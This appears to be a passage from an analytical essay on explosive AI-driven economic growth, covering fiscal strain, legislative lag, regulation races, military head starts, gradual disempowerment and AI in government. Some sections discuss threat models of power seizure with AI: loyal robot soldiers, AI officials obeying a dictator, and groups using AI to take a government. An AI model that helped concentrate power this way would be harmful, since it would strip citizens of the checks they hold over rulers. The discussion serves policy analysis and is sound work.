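Most of these proposals assume that the new income has already arrived, but the losses could come first. A worker who loses her job stops paying income tax and starts claiming benefits within weeks. The company that replaces her may pay little extra tax for years, because it can deduct interest and often write off new equipment faster than it wears out.

In the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, US GDP is $10 trillion higher than in their modest scenario, but labour income is about $20 trillion in both. Wage taxes would therefore bring in no more money than in the modest scenario, while unemployment would be about three times as high.

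Interest rates could rise at the same time, even before growth speeds up, because investors who expect fast growth want higher returns. The US federal government owes roughly a year's GDP. If a government with that much debt had to refinance a fifth of it every year and real interest rates rose by eight percentage points, its yearly interest bill would be 4.8% of GDP higher after three years. That is nearly a fifth of what the US now collects in tax.

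Growth would shrink the government's existing debt relative to the economy. In the tenfold example, a debt of 100 falls from 100% of output to 10%. But the same debt goes from about four times the government's yearly revenue to about eight times, unless the government finds something other than wages to tax.

Borrowing more to get through the transition would be risky. In the formula that links interest rates to growth, the interest rate equals impatience plus θ times the growth rate, where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With impatience at 1% and growth at 15%, the interest rate is 16% if θ is 1, and new debt grows only slightly faster than the economy. If θ is 2, the rate is 31%, and the debt grows by about 14% a year relative to GDP even if the government borrows only to pay interest.

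Households with mortgages would face a similar problem. On a $300,000 variable-rate loan, a rise from 4% to 12% increases the yearly interest from $12,000 to $36,000, perhaps just as the borrower's job disappears. The house could lose value too. If investors expect rents to stay flat, a house that rents for $15,000 a year is worth $300,000 to an investor who wants a 5% return, but only $125,000 to one who wants 12%. Borrowers with fixed rates would be much safer as long as they kept an income, and their banks would bear the loss from higher rates instead.

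Governments could protect themselves in the same way by borrowing now at fixed rates for 30 years and by buying shares in AI companies before revenue from wage taxes starts to fall. Both measures would cost money today to prepare for AI progress that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought unlikely by 2030.

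## Whether governments and laws could keep pace

Taxing machines or setting up a public fund requires new laws, which take time to write. At today's growth rates, the delay rarely matters. An economy growing by 2% a year is only 4% larger after a two-year legislative process. If output doubled every year, the economy would be four times as large by then, and rules designed at the start of the process would be out of date.

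### How much would change during the wait

| Process | Time taken | Growth meanwhile at 2% a year | At 30% a year | If output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US Congress, after which unpassed bills lapse | 2 years | 4% | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| US federal civil case, from filing to trial | About 3 years | 6% | 2.2 times | 8 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | 7% | 2.3 times | 10 times |
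| US environmental impact statement | 4.5 years | 9% | 3.3 times | 23 times |
| Gap between five-yearly economic surveys | 5 years | 10% | 3.7 times | 32 times |
| UN Law of the Sea treaty, from first talks to entry into force | 21 years | 52% | 250 times | 2 million times |

US agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before they approve many large projects. Between 2010 and 2018, these statements took 4.5 years on average, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, and recent statements have been quicker.

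Official statistics would also fall behind. The detailed US input-output tables that Binder used in 2026 describe the economy of 2017. If output doubled every year, tables that old would describe an economy 0.2% as large as the current one. Even the first estimate of quarterly GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and output would grow by another 6% in that month.

Some laws would remain more effective than others as the economy grew. A ban on fraud works as well with a thousand factories as with ten, provided there are enough inspectors and judges. But a limit on each factory's pollution allows four times as much in total once there are four times as many factories.

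Governments can also move much faster than the table suggests. In March 2020, Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. In 1963, after years of failed talks, negotiators in Moscow agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. Binder notes that the US government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in 2026. These cases show that institutions can act quickly when leaders agree that something is urgent. They are weaker evidence that governments could act this quickly every month for years, or that their decisions would be good.

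### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

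If progress became ten times as fast, people's thinking and the election cycle would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

A century of progress in a decade would take growth of about 13% a year, which is below the 30% that counts as explosive. This assumes that productivity normally grows by 1.25% a year, which would multiply it by about 3.5 over a century. New weapons and new kinds of crime could therefore overwhelm institutions even if growth never reached 30%. In Binder's scenario, which assumes no new technology beyond AI and robots, regulators would instead face familiar things in enormous numbers.

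One possible response is to concentrate on making superintelligence safe and let it solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, is less valuable if AI will soon do it far better. But they think other preparations can't wait:

- Some dangers would arrive before superintelligence could help. A group might use less advanced AI to seize a government, and it would then control whatever AI came next.
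- Treaties and institutions take years to set up, and officials need time to learn about AI. Political terms also last for years, so the people in office at the start might make most of the decisions.
- Early rules tend to last. The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in almost 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by around 2027. These could determine who may claim resources beyond Earth.
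- Rivals can agree to share power only while neither knows who will win. The US and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but the winner would have no reason to offer the deal afterwards.

The last of these has a weakness, because the winner would have no reason to keep an earlier promise either. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible, and suggest that AI could help by checking or enforcing it. Distributing chip factories and data centres among several countries in advance seems more reliable, since it doesn't depend on the winner's goodwill.

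### Rules that could slow growth

Governments might also try to slow the economy down, an objection that Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously in their review. Training advanced AI requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide and therefore fairly easy to regulate. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. A few visible disasters might create public support for such measures.

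They nevertheless think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the potential profits are enormous and enforcement would get harder as AI became cheaper to train. They cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a system that needs a conspicuous data centre today would need one a tenth of the size within two and a half to four and a half years.

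Regulations would slow the physical economy only if they affected something that robot factories need, such as power lines. Even then, a slow permit system need not reduce the growth rate if companies apply early enough. If permits took 4.5 years and output doubled every year, companies would have to apply for 23 times as many power stations as they were building at the time, and officials would have to process all those applications.

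The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) doubts that present institutions could survive even a fraction of this pace. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's sustained growth of around 10% a year, but the Foundation replies that China started from a much lower base. It offers the analogy of a car passenger, who can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. It says that anyone who expects growth to break through every regulatory obstacle is implicitly predicting massive violations of property rights and a change of regime.

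The Foundation frames the problem usefully but asserts the limit without measuring it. Doubling the number of mines and pylons every year would mean building on a lot of land whose owners now have a right to object. A government could take away that right, so the argument shows what people might have to give up for explosive growth, but not that such growth is impossible.

### Why rivals might ignore the rules

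Binder accepts that regulation would slow things down but doubts it could stop them. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. If the US gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never go away. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise argue that if even one country waived its permits and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

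If a country with 1% of world output doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, it would produce more than all other countries combined in about seven years. If its economy grew at 30% a year instead, this would take about 20 years.

But a small country could not begin alone, because it would need chips, machine tools and robot parts from abroad. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. A few governments acting together could probably delay such a country for years. It is doubtful that they would, since each would also be tempted to go first.

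Regulation could also keep growth below the explosive threshold of 30% a year without stopping it. Binder's middle estimate, after allowing for construction delays and consumption, is 38% a year. Rules that cut that rate by a quarter would bring it below the threshold, but growth would still be faster than any large economy has sustained, and institutions might still not have enough time to adapt.

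### Reactors, clones and bombers

Nuclear power shows how much regulation can slow a technology. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started commercial operation 15 and 16 years after their owner applied for a licence. Both safety rules and serious construction problems contributed to the delay. France, by contrast, got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors within roughly 15 years of deciding to expand nuclear power. Countries that held back from nuclear power did not fall far behind, because coal and gas produced electricity at a similar cost. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen by almost half since the mid-1990s.

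Restraint has worked even better with human cloning. Dozens of countries ban it, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person in the three decades since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. But human cloning offered little profit and no military advantage, so countries lost little by banning it.

The Second World War is the opposite case. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled each year on average, though it roughly tripled in 1941 and rose by only about 12% in 1944. The government stopped the production of civilian cars, rationed petrol and food, controlled prices and decided which factories got metal. This fits Binder's argument, because the fear of losing to a rival overcame nearly every ordinary obstacle. It also fits the Foundation's argument, because Americans temporarily gave up much of their economic freedom.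 Even with all this effort, and many unemployed people to hire at the start, the economy as a whole grew by less than 20% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu also cite the older example of Britain, which from the 1780s tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

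They are probably right about the incentives. Restraint lasted for decades where a technology had good substitutes or little strategic value. Robots that could build more robots would have no good substitute and great military value, so the wartime example seems closer. It is less clear when governments would start to see them that way. If the early growth looked like an ordinary investment boom, existing regulations might remain in force for years before anyone treated them as a threat to national security.

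### The military value of a head start

If two economies double every year and one starts two years earlier, the earlier one always produces four times as much as the other. Binder points out that the leader could make four times as many drones and shells without any defence workers, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A country with a small population could then have more firepower than a much more populous one.

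Accelerating growth would widen the gap between a leading country and one behind it, even if both followed the same path. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies grow along the same accelerating curve, one a period ahead of the other. The leader is about 20 times as large as the other after one period and about 150 times as large after two.

The first country to develop AGI might not stay ahead. Authoritarian governments could force people to save more and ignore environmental rules, so MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that industrial growth would shift power away from democracies. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. The Second World War gives some reason to doubt that it could, because democracies cut consumption and took over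 factories once they felt threatened.

Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes about 30 years to double. But a country can have a much larger economy than another without a matching lead in technology. The US economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's, which is three doublings and would imply a 90-year lead, but American weapons are not that far ahead of British ones.

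Nuclear weapons limit what a larger army can achieve. A country with a few hundred warheads can deter an enemy that has four or even forty times as many tanks. MacAskill and Moorhouse think new technology could remove that protection if one side developed truly effective missile defences. A rival that saw this coming might attack first, while its missiles could still get through. Faster growth would make this more dangerous, because the rival could have only months between noticing the threat and losing the ability to respond.

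### Governments that need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Governments have always needed their citizens to pay taxes and fight. Binder thinks this need has helped keep rulers accountable, and that full automation would remove that need. *Position* makes a similar argument, drawing on work by Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment". On this account, people lose influence without any machine having to rebel, because AI does more and more of what they used to do and governments become less and less responsive to people whose help they no longer need.

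The usual comparison is with countries that depend on natural resources. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays whose title adapts the economists' term "resource curse", gives the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example. The country has trillions of dollars' worth of resources, but an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The argument is that a government funded by mines has no incentive to pay ordinary people or invest in them. *Position* therefore recommends that governments pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

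*Position* also says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens receive generous public services but have little say in how their rulers govern. These two countries better illustrate the danger in a very rich automated economy, where a government could easily afford to keep everyone comfortable and still ignore what they wanted.

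Political scientists disagree about whether natural resources cause authoritarian rule. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) followed individual countries over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. The published version (2011) explains why comparing different countries can mislead. Weak courts, for example, could both discourage other industries and help a dictator stay in power. The country would then depend heavily on oil and be undemocratic, even if neither caused the other.

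The effect of oil money on politics may also depend on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the oil in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, and there is stronger evidence for the years since then that oil money helps dictators survive. Future governments that collected the profits from automation directly would be more like oil-producing governments after the takeovers than before them.

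The taxpayer-and-soldier theory does not easily explain why pensioners have influence. Most pay relatively little tax on earnings and none serve in the army, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because they vote. Voting rights might protect everyone else in the same way after automation, but rights need people to enforce them. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a dictator with robot soldiers and AI officials would not have to worry about such refusals. He could replace his whole staff with a saved copy of a perfectly loyal AI system whenever he liked.

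*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states rely on loyalty, honour and the fear of punishment, none of which motivates a machine. They would also be vulnerable to hacking and have many more unemployed citizens with good reason to be angry. The disagreement is mostly about whether rulers could reliably make AI obey them. If they could, angry citizens would have little power, since they could no longer strike and the police would never change sides. If they could not, the rulers might lose power too, though not necessarily to their citizens.

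*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers the gradual version about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that society could fix problems as they appear. That last argument is reasonable at today's pace, but much less reassuring if the economy grows fourfold while a legislature considers the problem, or if the people who would have to fix it benefit from leaving it alone.

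### Speeding up government with AI

AI could help governments as well as companies. It could draft laws, check permit applications, forecast the effects of a policy and answer ministers' technical questions at any hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that AI negotiators could make treaties easier to agree on. Two countries could give their secrets to AI systems that worked out a deal and then deleted everything except the terms.

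Governments are not yet well placed to do this. In 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models available to the public, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who recommend changing the rules on buying and using AI, agreeing confidentiality terms with AI companies, and training staff early.

Steps that AI couldn't speed up would limit the gains. Suppose a permit takes 54 months, including 30 months of analysis and writing, 12 months of public consultation and wildlife surveys, and 12 months in court. If AI did the analysis and writing in a day, the permit would still take two years. An economy that doubled every year would quadruple in that time. AI might also lengthen some steps, because opponents could use it to write thousands of detailed objections.

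Some of the remaining delay comes from schedules that nobody reconsidered. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after the vaccine's maker announced the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If output doubled every year, it would grow by about 3% in 15 days, more than the US economy normally grows in a year.

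Other delays, such as notice periods, give people time to learn about a decision and object to it. An official's AI assistant doesn't help those people read faster, so removing the delays would speed up government partly by giving citizens less influence. Officials might also refuse an illegal order, and replacing them with AI would remove that safeguard unless the AI was instructed to refuse such orders too. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI companies and governments to settle in advance what an AI system should do if a president's order seems to conflict with the constitution.

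Legislatures could save time without giving up debate by passing laws now that take effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, a new tax on capital could start automatically if labour's share of output fell below 45%. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a similar trigger for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The trigger would have to rely on figures that are available quickly and that companies can't easily manipulate. Labour's share is published every quarter, but there is no official measure of how much AI research AI does, and the companies that could supply one would be the first affected by the law.
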